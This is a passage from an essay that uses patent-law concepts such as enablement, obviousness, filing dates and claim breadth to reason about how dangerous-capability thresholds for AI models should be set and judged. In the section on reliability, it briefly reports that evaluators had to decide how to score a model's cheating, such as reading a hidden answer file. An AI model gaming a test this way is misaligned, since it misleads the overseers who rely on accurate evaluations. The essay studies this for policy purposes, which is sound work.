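Near-simultaneous discovery is better evidence, because lack of effort cannot explain a success, but it counts only if the teams worked independently. Kojima and colleagues built on Wei and colleagues' work, so the four months between the two papers suggest only that the step from one to the other was short. If several unconnected teams succeed soon after a new tool comes out, the tool was probably the only thing missing.

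Published warnings against a method are also evidence in patent law that the method was not obvious. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a battery partly because the prior art had warned of risks in using electrodes of that type. By the same logic, an elicitation method would be less obvious if it had failed in earlier published experiments. Applying this rule to a threshold would be unsafe, because attackers may ignore the warning and a method that fails on one model may work on the next. Reference-grafting, for example, worked even though results from an earlier benchmark had suggested that editing a model's internal activity was a poor approach.

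In *Schlumberger*, Jacob also wanted to know how experts had reacted at the time, both before and after the invention. Testers could easily create this kind of evidence if, before each test, several of them separately wrote down which techniques they would try and how likely each was to work. A successful technique that appeared on most lists was obvious to try, and one that appeared on none probably was not.

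### Which question a threshold should ask

If a method is already public, a threshold should be based on enablement, meaning whether the reference elicitor, given the publication, could get the ability from the model within the effort limit. It does not matter how hard the method was to discover or whether the developer's own testers had heard of it.

For a method that nobody has published, drafters should start with the obviousness question but change it in two ways. They should assume a motive, because the threshold exists to guard against people who want the dangerous ability. They should also replace the reasonable expectation of success with an estimate of how likely a search within the effort limit is to succeed. A 10% chance would hardly make an invention obvious in American law. But if 30 groups searched independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed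 is about 96%. If a successful group published its method, everyone else would only have to follow instructions.

Testers cannot list methods that do not exist yet, but they can search for them. This gives them an advantage over patent courts, which have to imagine someone who does not know the invention and may be misled by hindsight. Testers of a new model do not know what will work, so if they have the reference elicitor's skill and budget, their search directly tests whether a method is obvious. If they find one, the capability counts, but a failure to find one stands only until someone publishes a method that works.

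Where the threshold concerns misuse by outsiders, the obviousness question also applies to a method the developer has found but kept secret, because outsiders would have to find it themselves. If the developer's staff found the method in an afternoon using public knowledge, outsiders will probably find it too. If the staff needed a year and inside knowledge of how the company had trained the model, the case for counting the ability is weaker, at least until someone leaks the method.

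## The date at which skill and knowledge are fixed

Courts ask the patent question as of a fixed date, normally the day the inventor files the application. The skilled person has only the knowledge and tools that the field had on that day. Premise 4 is that the question carries over to AI models, which people go on using and improving for years. But an elicitation method that nobody knows about when a company releases a model may be standard a year later.

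### The filing-date rule

The USPTO manual gives the example of a disclosure that would have failed if filed on 2 January 1990 but might pass if filed on 2 January 1996, because other people may have published a missing technique or made a difficult step routine in the meantime. An inventor who filed in 1990 cannot rely on that later work. The Federal Circuit held in *Chiron* that a patent "cannot enable technology that arises after the date of application". Without this rule, an applicant could file a vague idea early, wait for others to make it work, and then claim their results.

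The rule also limits what evidence can be used. Under *In re Gunn* (1976), information first published after the filing date generally cannot show what people knew on that date. *Gould v. Quigg* (1987), a case about a light amplifier, allowed a limited use of later publications. They could not make up for deficiencies in Gould's application, but an expert could draw on one when testifying about the level of skill at the time of filing. Nobody had built such an amplifier when Gould filed, and the court held that this alone was no reason to reject his application.

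The patent office has to respect the date as well. Under *In re Hogan* (1977), it may use a later document against an applicant only if the document shows what skilled people knew on or before the filing date. A later document can be evidence of this because, if skilled people still cannot do something years after the filing, they probably could not do it then. In *In re Wright* (1993), the applicant had succeeded with one virus in one animal but claimed far more. An article published five years after he filed supported the office's view that such viruses were too unpredictable for skilled people to have expected the same success with others.

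A later success is weaker evidence, because it may depend on later tools. An applicant may submit experiments done after filing to prove that the invention works, but the examiner has to compare the steps, materials and conditions used with those in the application. The experiments count only if they used the application's guidance and what was already well known at filing.

These rules would work well for judging a past decision about an AI model. Suppose a developer tests a model in March 2026, finds no dangerous capability and releases it, and an outside team elicits one a year later. If the team used only tools that were public in March 2026, the reference elicitor could probably have done the same at release. If the team needed a harness first published in December 2026, its success is little evidence of what the reference elicitor could have done in March. If several well-equipped teams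 try in 2027 and fail, the developer's original finding looks sound. To check such cases, a tribunal would need an unaltered copy of the model and dated copies of the tools, so developers and testers would have to keep them.

### Judging a method after someone has shown it

Courts usually rule on a patent years after the filing date, when the judge or jury already knows that the invention works. A solution tends to look easy once someone has explained it, an effect known as hindsight bias. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel describes his experiments measuring this bias in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016).

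Participants acted as jurors in a scenario about a simple invention adapted from a real patent dispute. All received the same account of the field, the prior art and the problem the inventor was working on. One group then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. The other group read one more sentence, which revealed the invention, before making the same judgment.

| Invention | Called it obvious without seeing the solution | Called it obvious after seeing it |
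|---|---|---|
| Baseball training product | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

If the extra sentence had no effect, gaps this large would appear less than once in a thousand experiments. Mandel considers the effect greater than in other legal judgments, where earlier studies found that hindsight changed 24% to 34% of decisions. The gaps here are 37 and 31 percentage points, so one is only slightly above that range and the other is within it.

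Warning the jurors about hindsight made no significant difference, and neither did the courts' other usual remedies, the questions from *Graham* and the Federal Circuit's old test, which required a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine earlier ideas. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel argues that hindsight also distorts decisions on enablement. In *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), he recommends splitting the patent office's decision into two stages, so that people assess the problem before they learn the solution. He had already proposed something similar for jury trials, and he knows of no other way to eliminate the bias.

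Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, think patent lawyers worry too much about hindsight. They point out that Mandel's jurors were law students, and that courts already welcome some later facts, such as an invention's commercial success. They would judge evidence by whether it makes the decision more accurate, whenever it arose. This is a fair objection to reading too much into the experiments, which show that people change their answers but not which answer is right. Learning that a problem has a simple solution does tell us something about how hard it was. Lunney and Johnson also think the fear of hindsight helped to weaken the obviousness requirement. Among patent holders who lost infringement cases, about 65% lost because of obviousness between the 1940s and 1982, but fewer than 5% did in 2005.

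A tribunal judging an elicitation method after it had been shown to work would face the same difficulty. It is hard now to imagine a competent tester who would not have thought of asking a model to reason step by step. In a psychology experiment that Mandel cites, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised 3%. Someone who already knows which prompt works is likewise likely to overestimate how easily others would have found it.

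Hindsight does no harm when the tribunal is deciding whether the developer must add safeguards now, because the method is already public. But if the tribunal is deciding whether to fine the developer for releasing the model without those safeguards, hindsight could lead it to fault a developer who had been careful.

For the second kind of decision, a tribunal could borrow Mandel's idea and ask a panel to plan its tests from the literature up to the release date, before anyone reveals the method. But panel members who work in the field will probably have heard of the method already. An old AI model would avoid this problem. Haque, Rose and DeSetto, in a proposal that Ni mentions, suggest that the patent office keep generative AI models "indexed by month, year, or even day" to estimate what a skilled person could have got from one at the time. An archived model without internet access cannot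 draw on a technique published after its training ended, so using one is more reliable than asking a current model to disregard later information. When Perritt had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess whether a patent was obvious, Claude wrongly counted a document filed after the patent application as prior art.

### A skilled person with AI tools

The date also determines which tools the skilled person has, and these increasingly include AI. Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that this could eventually end the patent system. He reasoned that if inventors in a field routinely use AI, the skilled person should have it too. As machines do more of the inventing, the standard should become what would be obvious to a machine, and it will rise as machines improve. In a passage that Perritt quotes, Abbott concludes that every invention may one day be "obvious to commonly used computers".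 He thought this need not be a disaster, because if ordinary workers with AI can invent whatever people need, patents may no longer be necessary as an incentive. He also suggested giving several machines the same problem to see if they reproduce the invention, which is close to how testers already examine AI models.

In 2024 the American patent office asked the public how AI affects the skilled person. Perritt reproduces many of the questions, including whether the "person" must be human, how the office should decide which AI tools are in common use, and whether AI changes the Wands factors. He answers that the person need not be human, that examiners should assume access to the leading chatbots, and that AI makes enablement easier to satisfy because it can explain an obscure patent to the reader. He adds that inventors should still have to disclose concrete information.

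Drug companies were less supportive. According to Ni, Amgen told the office that a person with AI would have extraordinary skill, not ordinary skill. PhRMA, the industry's American trade association, called the use of AI in drug discovery recent and highly experimental. The office has since revised its guidance on inventors who use AI, and in October 2025 it announced a pilot programme that shows applicants the results of AI searches. Neither step establishes which tools the skilled person has.

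The Federal Circuit came closer to an answer in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a dispute over health technology. It accepted that the skilled person could apply machine learning generally, not only for the exact purposes described in the earlier documents. Ni infers that a skilled person in drug research could use any published machine learning algorithm, but doubts that this would make everything obvious. Drug companies keep their best data and model settings secret, so the skilled person might be less capable than real inventors, and routine results could look surprising.

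Ni reviews a proposal to give the skilled person the best available AI model instead of an ordinary one. He objects that American law requires ordinary skill, and that a court would struggle to identify the best model at a past date without hindsight. For drugs, he would eventually replace the obviousness test with one that also considers commercial viability. His objections to using the best model carry less weight for a capability threshold, because drafters can require more than ordinary skill and testers who examine a model today can use the best AI assistant available today.

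Perritt thinks patents can survive because AI can imitate Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of possibilities, but not Nikola Tesla, who reported that the idea for his motor came to him suddenly during a walk. On his view, an invention that comes from a flash of insight would stay non-obvious. This distinction is doubtful. Under the American patent statute, as Perritt acknowledges, how an invention was made cannot count against a patent. A court would also find it hard to tell a flash of insight from a long search. Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems are evidence against his claim that AI cannot reach ideas nobody has written down. Even if the distinction held, it would help few developers, because most elicitation consists of trying many possibilities, as Edison did.

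Perritt writes in passing that if machines can experiment tirelessly, "no level of experimentation is undue". This remark matters more for AI testing. A limit on hours of human labour would then exclude almost nothing, since an AI agent could do the work unattended. A spending limit would still exclude some work, because the agent's computing time costs money.

### The elicitor improves and the model does not

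AI systems can already do part of the elicitor's job. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues had a language model read records of earlier attempts at a task and rewrite the prompt. This approach outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method, which trains the model itself, on average and with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own harness while the underlying model stayed the same. The agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, and the improved harness also helped other models. Fine-tuning has been harder to automate. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one processor to train small models. The best agent's models averaged less than half the score of the makers' own tuned versions, though an agent did better than the makers on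 at least one narrow task.

None of these experiments concerned dangerous capabilities, and all used tasks that a computer can score. Progress will probably be slower where results are hard to check, as in biology. But even if a model's weights never change, the elicitors working on it will be more capable each year, and they may include newer models from the same developer.

Patent law ignores progress made after the fixed date mainly because it would be unfair for the applicant to profit from other people's later work. That reason does not apply to a capability threshold, which exists to prevent harm. An attack is just as harmful if the attacker relied on a tool that someone else invented after the model's release.

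### Three ways to set the date

Suppose that on the day a developer releases a model, eliciting a certain capability from it would cost $300,000, and the effort limit is $100,000. Better tools steadily reduce the cost, so whether the capability falls within the limit may depend on the date used. Drafters could fix the elicitor's knowledge at the release date, let the date roll forward, or fix it at the release date plus a margin for expected progress, 12 months in this example.

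| Date for the elicitor's knowledge | If the cost halves every 6 months | If the cost halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Never counts | Never counts |
| Rolling date | Counts after about 9½ months | Counts after about 19 months |
| Release date plus 12 months | Counts from release | Never counts |

Fixing skill and knowledge at the *release date* gives the most certainty. The developer tests the model once, and later inventions cannot change the result. Customers can build products on the model without worrying that a new prompting technique will make it unavailable. But if the cost of eliciting a capability halves every six months, an attacker can elicit it for $75,000 after a year, and the threshold still does not apply. Developers would also have a reason to release a model just before a better harness came out.

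Drafters who choose this option should at least reset the date whenever the developer changes the model or gives users better tools for working with it. Even a small change can matter, as two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3.

With a *rolling date*, the threshold follows the real danger. If the cost of a capability halves every *h* months, it falls from *C* at release to the limit *L* after *h* × log₂(*C*/*L*) months. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then block certain requests, restrict access or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can do very little because it cannot recall the copies.

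Developers would have less certainty, because almost any capable model might eventually cross the threshold. They would have to keep retesting old models, including some that attackers have abandoned for better ones. They could also complain that they were being held responsible for other people's discoveries. That complaint would be justified if the law treated a late crossing as an offence, but much weaker if the crossing only created a duty to act from then on. Fixed dates for retesting, with an extra test when someone publishes an important new method, would make the burden easier to plan for.

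A *margin* requires the developer to assume at release that the elicitor already has the tools that will exist, say, 12 months later. The developer still gets a single decision while it can withhold the weights, but that decision depends on a forecast. If drafters expect the cost to halve every six months, a 12-month margin covers capabilities that cost up to $400,000 at release. If the cost actually halves every three months, the margin should have covered capabilities that cost up to $1.6 million. If it halves only once a year, the developer has to restrict a model for a capability that will still be too expensive after 12 months.

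Testers also can't use tools that do not exist yet, so they need a substitute. The simplest is a larger budget, in this example $400,000 instead of $100,000. AISI's results suggest that more computing time can replace some skill in cybersecurity, but a larger budget will not always have the same effect as a new idea. Testers could also use fine-tuning methods that outsiders do not have yet, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. After a year, a regulator could repeat some of the tests with the tools that had since appeared and correct the margin for the next models.

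The right choice depends mainly on whether the developer can still act after release. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, a rolling date with scheduled retests seems best, because the developer can add safeguards when they become necessary. For open weights, only a margin, of the three options, allows for progress before it is too late, and it should probably cover years rather than months. The release date is still the right one for deciding whether to punish a developer, because a developer should answer only for what it could have found out at the time. Premise 4 therefore holds for judging past conduct but not for deciding when a duty begins.

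## Breadth and reliability: one success or the whole class

Once drafters have fixed the tester, the effort and the date, they still have to define success. A model might write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) in one attempt out of fifty. Or it might succeed every time at one kind of attack and fail at ten others. Premise 5 is that drafters can specify how broad and reliable the result must be, making it clear whether one lucky success counts. Patent courts have said a good deal about breadth, most recently in disputes over antibodies.

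### 26 antibodies and a claim to all of them

PCSK9 is a protein that destroys the receptors that remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. Amgen and Sanofi each developed a drug containing an antibody that blocks PCSK9, and in 2011 each patented its own antibody, described by its exact sequence of amino acids. In 2014 Amgen obtained two further patents that claimed every antibody, whatever its sequence, that binds to certain places on PCSK9 and stops it from attaching to the receptors. Amgen then sued Sanofi for infringement.

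The patents gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies and two methods for finding more. The first, the "roadmap", was a series of laboratory steps for generating antibodies and testing what they did. The second, "conservative substitution", meant changing some amino acids in an antibody known to work and testing whether the new one worked too. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, Amgen's lawyer said that the company already had 384 examples when Sanofi began its research, and that the roadmap let skilled people make the antibodies "every time". Sanofi argued that the claims might cover millions of antibodies that Amgen had not taught anyone to make.

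The Federal Circuit agreed with Sanofi in 2021. Amgen had defined its antibodies by what they do, and the court said that for such claims the enablement inquiry may focus on breadth, "especially where predictability and guidance fall short" (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2021). The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld that ruling in *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). It held that a patent on an entire class must enable the entire class, and that "the more one claims, the more one must enable."

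The justices called Amgen's two methods little more than "research assignments". JD Supra reproduces their comparison with a combination lock that has 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, and so about 10¹³⁰ combinations. Trying combinations at random and writing down those that open the lock is a method, but it makes no single try more likely to succeed.

The Court relied on three older cases. Samuel Morse had claimed every means of communicating by telegraph, though he had described only some. Two rivals of Thomas Edison had made a lamp with carbonized paper and claimed all fibrous and textile materials, including the bamboo that Edison used. A glue maker had claimed every starch glue that performed like animal glue. In the lamp case, the broad claim might have survived if the inventors had identified a quality common to fibrous materials that made them especially suitable for lighting.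 A few examples can therefore support a claim to a whole class if the patent also discloses a "general quality" that runs through the class.

The patents fell short because they gave scientists no way to predict which untested antibodies would work. The total time needed to make every antibody did not decide the case.

### Why the screening in *Wands* was acceptable

The inventors in *Wands* also made and screened antibodies, and they won. According to the USPTO guidelines, the Federal Circuit saw no inconsistency between that result and Amgen's loss, because Amgen's claims covered antibodies far more diverse than its examples, the field was unpredictable, and the patents gave too little guidance.

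The purpose of the screening probably explains more of the difference between the two cases. Anyone who wanted to run Wands's hepatitis test needed only one suitable antibody, which one successful search would provide. Amgen claimed the antibodies themselves, so each successful search produced one member of the class and left the rest unknown. This doesn't fully reconcile the cases, because Wands's claims extended to tests using any antibody of the right class and strength. Judge Newman objected to that breadth in her dissent, which is closer to *Amgen* than the majority opinion is.

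In the Federal Circuit's *Baxalta Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2023), Baxalta's patent claimed antibodies that help blood clot in people with haemophilia A. The claim covered potentially millions of antibodies, but the patent disclosed 11. Haug Partners' *Baxalta's Antibody Patent Held Invalid Under Amgen's Enablement Standard* explains that the company argued a skilled person could find the others by the routine screening described in the patent. The court replied that "random trial-and-error discovery, without more, constitutes unreasonable experimentation".

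A tribunal could easily misapply that sentence to AI, because running a model many times and keeping the outputs that work is also random trial and error. If the tribunal called this method unreasonable for that reason alone, it would exclude one of the easiest ways to elicit a capability. The search in *Baxalta* was inadequate because it could not produce the whole class, but an attacker usually needs only one working output, much as a user of the assay in *Wands* needed only one antibody.

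### Ranges whose upper end nobody could reach

A claim can also be broad because it covers a range of values. Medytox wanted to patent a way of treating frown lines with a botulinum toxin free of animal protein. Its claim required a responder rate (the share of patients who respond well) of "50% or greater" after 16 weeks. The patent reported at most three rates above 50%: 52%, 61% and 62%.

In *Medytox, Inc. v. Galderma S.A.* (2023), Medytox argued that the 50% rate in its patent claim was a yes-or-no threshold, which its results passed. The patent office's board read the claim as a range from 50% to 100% and found that a skilled person could not get above 62% without undue experimentation. The Federal Circuit upheld the board. The judges saw no real difference between the readings, since a treatment with a 95% rate would fall within the claim under either.

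The USPTO manual describes an older case of the same kind, *In re Fisher* (1970), about an arthritis treatment with a potency of "at least" a given value. The applicant was the first to pass that value, but the court held that this did not entitle him to every more potent version.

A capability threshold of "50% or greater" uses the same words as Medytox's claim but has the opposite logic. A patent owner wants the whole range from 50% up, while a threshold is only used to establish whether a model has reached 50%. A model that succeeds 52% of the time has crossed the threshold, and nobody needs to prove that a tester could raise the rate to 100%.

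The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach to ranges in *Regeneron v. Kymab* (2020). Regeneron had patented mice with a mixture of human and mouse antibody genes, which solved the problem of weak immune systems in earlier mice with human antibody genes. The claims covered mice with any amount of the human variable region, the stretch of DNA that determines what an antibody binds to. When Regeneron filed in 2001, a skilled team could insert only a small part of that region, but the most valuable mice were those with all of it. The Court of Appeal upheld the patent because every mouse in the range would share the benefit of Regeneron's idea. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one, holding that a principle useful across a range does not enable products that nobody can yet make.

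The majority added that a range matters only if it affects the product's value, so a challenger cannot defeat a patent on a mouse by dividing the claim according to tail length.

### How many failures an enabled invention may have

A patent claim to a class can be valid even if some members of the class do not work. In *Atlas Powder v. du Pont* (1984), Atlas had patented explosives made from a water-in-oil emulsion. The patent listed many salts, fuels and emulsifiers, which could form thousands of combinations, but did not identify which combinations would work. Du Pont pointed out that Atlas had recorded about 40% of some 300 experiments as failures.

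Atlas won. The trial judge accepted that "failed" in those records meant the result was not ideal under all conditions, and a patent does not require that it be. Skilled people could turn many of the failures into better emulsions with slight changes, and a known principle of emulsion chemistry helped them choose the ingredients. The Federal Circuit agreed. According to the USPTO manual, the test is whether a skilled person can tell, with no more effort than the field normally requires, which untried versions will work. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that hardly any patent would be valid under a stricter rule, because an opponent can always imagine some version that fails.

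The 40% figure is not a limit on failures, just as 2.8% was not a minimum success rate in *Wands*. The court's interest in what "failed" meant does carry over to AI testing. If a model stops after completing 30 steps of a 32-step attack, the testers will record a failure, but a human attacker might finish the last two steps in an hour. If the threshold is whether the model assists an attacker, that run should probably count as a success.

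### One example against a whole class

A patent must also claim something new, and a single example has much more effect on this requirement. In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), the applicants claimed a titanium alloy with 0.2–0.4% molybdenum and 0.6–0.9% nickel. A graph in an earlier Russian article had a data point for an alloy with 0.25% molybdenum and 0.75% nickel. That one point defeated the claim to the entire range, although the article did not mention the corrosion resistance the applicants had discovered.

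One earlier example therefore defeats a claim to a class, but teaching one example does not enable the class. Both rules work against the applicant because the applicant claims a right over every member. That right would take away any member the public already has, and it would exceed what the inventor has taught if nobody can make most of the members.

Suppose a rule restricts any model capable of "assisting cyberattacks". One successful attack could be treated as enough on its own to show that capability, like the Russian alloy, or as far short of the whole class, like one of Amgen's 26 antibodies.

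One argument for letting a single success count is logical. A developer who wants to release the model in effect claims that it cannot assist any kind of cyberattack, so one success refutes the claim. This puts the developer in the same position as the patent applicant. Another argument is that one success can be enough for harm, since an attacker can choose the kind of attack that works.

If one success is enough, a wide class covers almost every model. Any competent chatbot can draft a fraudulent email, and that assists a cyberattack. A regulator who wants to stop a company from developing a model on this ground is also making a general claim about the model's abilities, and one success may reflect a memorised answer or an unusually weak target. On this view, the regulator should have to show that the model has the ability across the class, or at least a general quality that applies across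 it. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in unfamiliar software has a skill useful in many kinds of attack, so a few varied successes could support a conclusion about others. *Kymab* is a reason not to take this inference too far, because a skill that would help with every kind of attack may still not be enough for the hardest.

The choice also determines what happens when drafters widen the class. The USPTO guidelines describe *In re Starrett* (2023), in which the applicant claimed a computer medium for telepathic communication in terms that contained 47 "or" clauses and potentially covered over 140 trillion versions. Each "or" added to what he had to enable, and he lost. Adding an "or" to a threshold for an AI model makes the rule stricter if one success can trigger it. If the threshold requires success across the whole class, a cautious drafter who adds kinds of attack weakens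 the rule, because the developer has more chances to find something the model cannot do.

A hypothetical list contains 50 kinds of attack, ten of them severe. A weak model carries out 12 of the 50, none severe, while a strong model carries out 45, including all ten severe ones.

| Rule | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| One success among all 50 kinds | Triggers | Triggers |
| Success at all 50 kinds | Does not trigger | Does not trigger |
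| One success among the ten severe kinds | Does not trigger | Triggers |
| Success at all ten severe kinds | Does not trigger | Triggers |

Only the narrow class distinguishes the two models. The last two rules would still give different results for a third model that managed three of the ten severe kinds. Success at one kind should be enough in that case, since any of the three could cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Drafters should define the class by severity and make success at any one kind trigger the duty. If a rule does require several kinds of attack, the point about the mouse's tail applies, and the kinds should differ in ways that affect the harm. Otherwise, a developer or a regulator could divide one kind into twenty trivial variants.

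OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires success against "many" hardened systems, a standard between one success and the whole class. Success against one weak target is therefore not enough, but two tribunals could reasonably disagree about whether five systems are many.

### How reliable a success has to be

METR's time horizons show how much the required reliability matters. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability. In March 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 59 minutes for a 50% chance of success and 15 minutes for 80%. If a threshold were set at 30-minute tasks, the model would cross it at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

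A 50% success rate can also describe two different kinds of model. One completes half the tasks on every attempt and never completes the rest. The other has an even chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each model gets three attempts per task, the first still completes half the tasks, while the second completes 87.5% on average. The first lacks breadth and the second lacks reliability, so a threshold should require repeated attempts at each task to tell them apart.

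Testers must also decide how to score cheating, such as reading a hidden answer file instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats 20 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those runs out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. For a dangerous capability, testers should ask whether the same trick would work outside the test. An answer file exists only in the test, but an unintended way into a simulated network may also exist in a real one.

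How much reliability to require depends on how much a failure harms the attacker. Someone developing an exploit on a private copy of the software can fail a thousand times without anybody noticing, but in a live attack, a failure may alert the defenders. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, the chance of eventual success is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), provided the attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying until success or exposure.

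| Success rate per attempt | Failures never expose the attacker | Each failure has a 20% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 36% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% |
| 80% | 100% | 95% |

A threshold for private preparation should therefore count even a low success rate, subject to the effort limit, while a threshold for live attacks could reasonably require a higher one. Biology may differ from both, because a novice who cannot tell which of ten answers is right gains less from a model that is right one time in ten.

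### A thousand users with a hundred attempts each

Patent law's skilled person is one person or one team, and courts do not ask whether any one of thousands of people following the same patent would get lucky. A widely used model has thousands of people trying at once, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be large even when each person's chance is very small.

Suppose an attempt to elicit some dangerous output succeeds once in 10,000 times. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, of seeing it at least once. If 1,000 users make 100 attempts each, the expected number of successes is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The tester could follow an effort limit of 100 attempts, report honestly that the model never produced the output, and still be wrong about what would happen after release.

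Drafters therefore have to decide whether the limit applies to each person or to everyone together. If the threshold requires at least an even chance of success within the limit, 100 attempts per person covers outputs with a success rate of about 0.7% or more per attempt. A limit of 100,000 attempts for everyone together is stricter, because it covers outputs with a success rate as low as about one in 144,000, roughly a thousand times lower.

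A limit per person is closer to patent law and easier to apply. Its result does not depend on the model's popularity, which a developer cannot know before release. Most users are not attackers, so multiplying by all of them would exaggerate the danger. An accidental success is harmless if the user does not recognise it or does not want to use it.

The argument for a total is that many successes are easy to copy. Once one person in a thousand has published a working prompt or exploit, the other 999 need only one attempt each. But if a success helps only the person who obtained it and does limited damage, the danger each person poses depends little on how many others are trying.

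The calculation does not apply to a task the model cannot do at all, because more attempts would not help. Some of the Erdős problems may have been like this for Astra. A crowd may also do better than the formula implies, because its members try different methods, while a single tester's attempts tend to be similar.

Testing for a total limit is expensive. If 100 attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence. AISI paid $10 for an average cybersecurity run, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $300,000 for one task, and more if a person had to check the outputs. A large developer could afford that for a few severe capabilities but not for a list of hundreds.

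A workable rule would keep the per-person limit as the default and add a combined limit where one success can be copied. The combined limit should be the number of plausible attackers multiplied by what each could spend, which leaves out the millions of ordinary users. A developer could argue for a lower combined limit if it runs the model on its own computers and can detect repeated attempts and block the accounts responsible. Premise 5 therefore holds in that drafters can specify all of this in numbers, but they would have to take the effect of a single success from the law of novelty and the number of attackers from outside patent law.

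## Proof, burden and the predictability of rulings

Premise 6 is that a tribunal can apply all this consistently from case to case. Even when a threshold's numbers are exact, someone has to decide whether the reference elicitor could have succeeded within them, usually on evidence that the developer holds. Patent law has detailed rules about who must prove what, but its record of producing predictable rulings is mixed.

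### Who has to prove what

American courts treat enablement as a question of law that rests on findings of fact. The facts include how long an experiment takes and how able people in the field are, and an appeal court normally accepts the lower tribunal's findings on them. The appeal court decides for itself whether the remaining work is "undue", because that is a question of law. In *Wands* both sides accepted the laboratory data, yet the patent office's board and the Federal Circuit drew opposite conclusions from them.

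While a patent application is pending, the burden of proof can shift from the examiner to the applicant. Under the USPTO manual, examiners should accept that a specification is enabling unless they can give specific technical reasons to doubt it. If they do, the applicant must produce evidence that would convince a skilled person. The examiner then weighs all the evidence and decides which conclusion is more likely, which is the "preponderance" standard, and may not rely on personal opinion.

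The law presumes that a granted patent is valid. As Golden notes, a challenger in an American trial court generally has to prove it invalid by "clear and convincing evidence". This is a heavier burden than showing that the patent is more likely than not invalid, though courts do not express it as a percentage.

The presumption makes sense only if examiners have checked the disclosure properly. *Examining Patent Disclosures* (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026) argues that the US patent office lacks a robust check, so examiners mistakenly grant patents that do not teach what they promise. IPWatchdog's *Pinning False Blame of Lack of Enablement In Issued Patents* (2019) defended the examiners with data from federal courts, where enablement challenges succeeded less often than challenges on the other main grounds. That comparison depends on which patents challengers chose to attack for lack of enablement,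 and it predates *Amgen*.

### Witnesses with too much skill or too little

A tribunal needs facts about the work from its witnesses, not just opinions, as *Brandstadter* showed. A witness can also be too skilled. Someone well above the ordinary level needs fewer experiments, so an examiner may challenge that person's statement unless it includes evidence of how many an ordinary practitioner would need. A witness may also have inside information. In *In re Brown* (1973), a witness had written the program that an invention required, but only after several meetings with the inventor. Nobody had established that the inventor told him only what was in the application, so his success did not prove that the application was enough.

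In *Kyocera v. ITC* (2022), a dispute over power nailers, the Federal Circuit held that anyone who testifies from the skilled person's point of view must have at least ordinary skill. Ordinary skill in that case included experience designing power nailers. Kyocera's expert had advanced engineering degrees and had worked on other fastening tools, but he lacked that experience, so the court excluded his testimony on infringement. In *Osseo Imaging v. Planmeca* (2024), the same court added that an expert may have acquired that skill after the date of the invention.

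In AI testing, the weight of a tester's evidence should depend on the result as well as the tester's skill. When an exceptionally able team tests a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, its failure is strong evidence that the reference elicitor would also fail, but its success is much weaker evidence that the reference elicitor would succeed. If an amateur succeeds, the reference elicitor almost certainly could too, while an amateur's failure proves little. The rule in *Kyocera* should therefore limit who may give opinions about the reference elicitor, but not who may report a success. Otherwise, a tribunal would exclude some of the best evidence of danger.

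### How consistent the rulings are

The skilled person gives the patent system a consistent grounding "at least in theory", according to *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen tested the theory against what judges write. They collected 7,053 American opinions that mention patents and the skilled person, and had trained coders read random samples. In a sample of 500, they found 318 that ruled on some point about the skilled person, mostly with little or no reasoning or evidence. About 12% of the trial court opinions and 6% of the appeal opinions gave moderate support for their rulings. At most 3% at either level thoroughly discussed who the skilled person was and what that person would know or do.

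Judges rarely mentioned the factors that are meant to determine the level of skill. The most common one, the type of problems met in the field, appeared in just over 4% of the opinions with a ruling. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen also compared 580 opinions and found that judges wrote no more about the skilled person when a patent joined distant technical fields than when it joined close ones. This is discouraging for AI testing, where the reference elicitor will usually be a team from several fields.

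Appeal courts seldom reversed these rulings. They reversed findings of fact about the skilled person in 4.5% of the appeals studied, the legal definition of the person in under 1%, and conclusions about what the person would have done in 16%. But low reversal rates are weak evidence that appeal courts agreed with the rulings, because few parties challenged them. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen read the briefs in 101 appeals and found arguments about the lower court's treatment of the skilled person in only 11.

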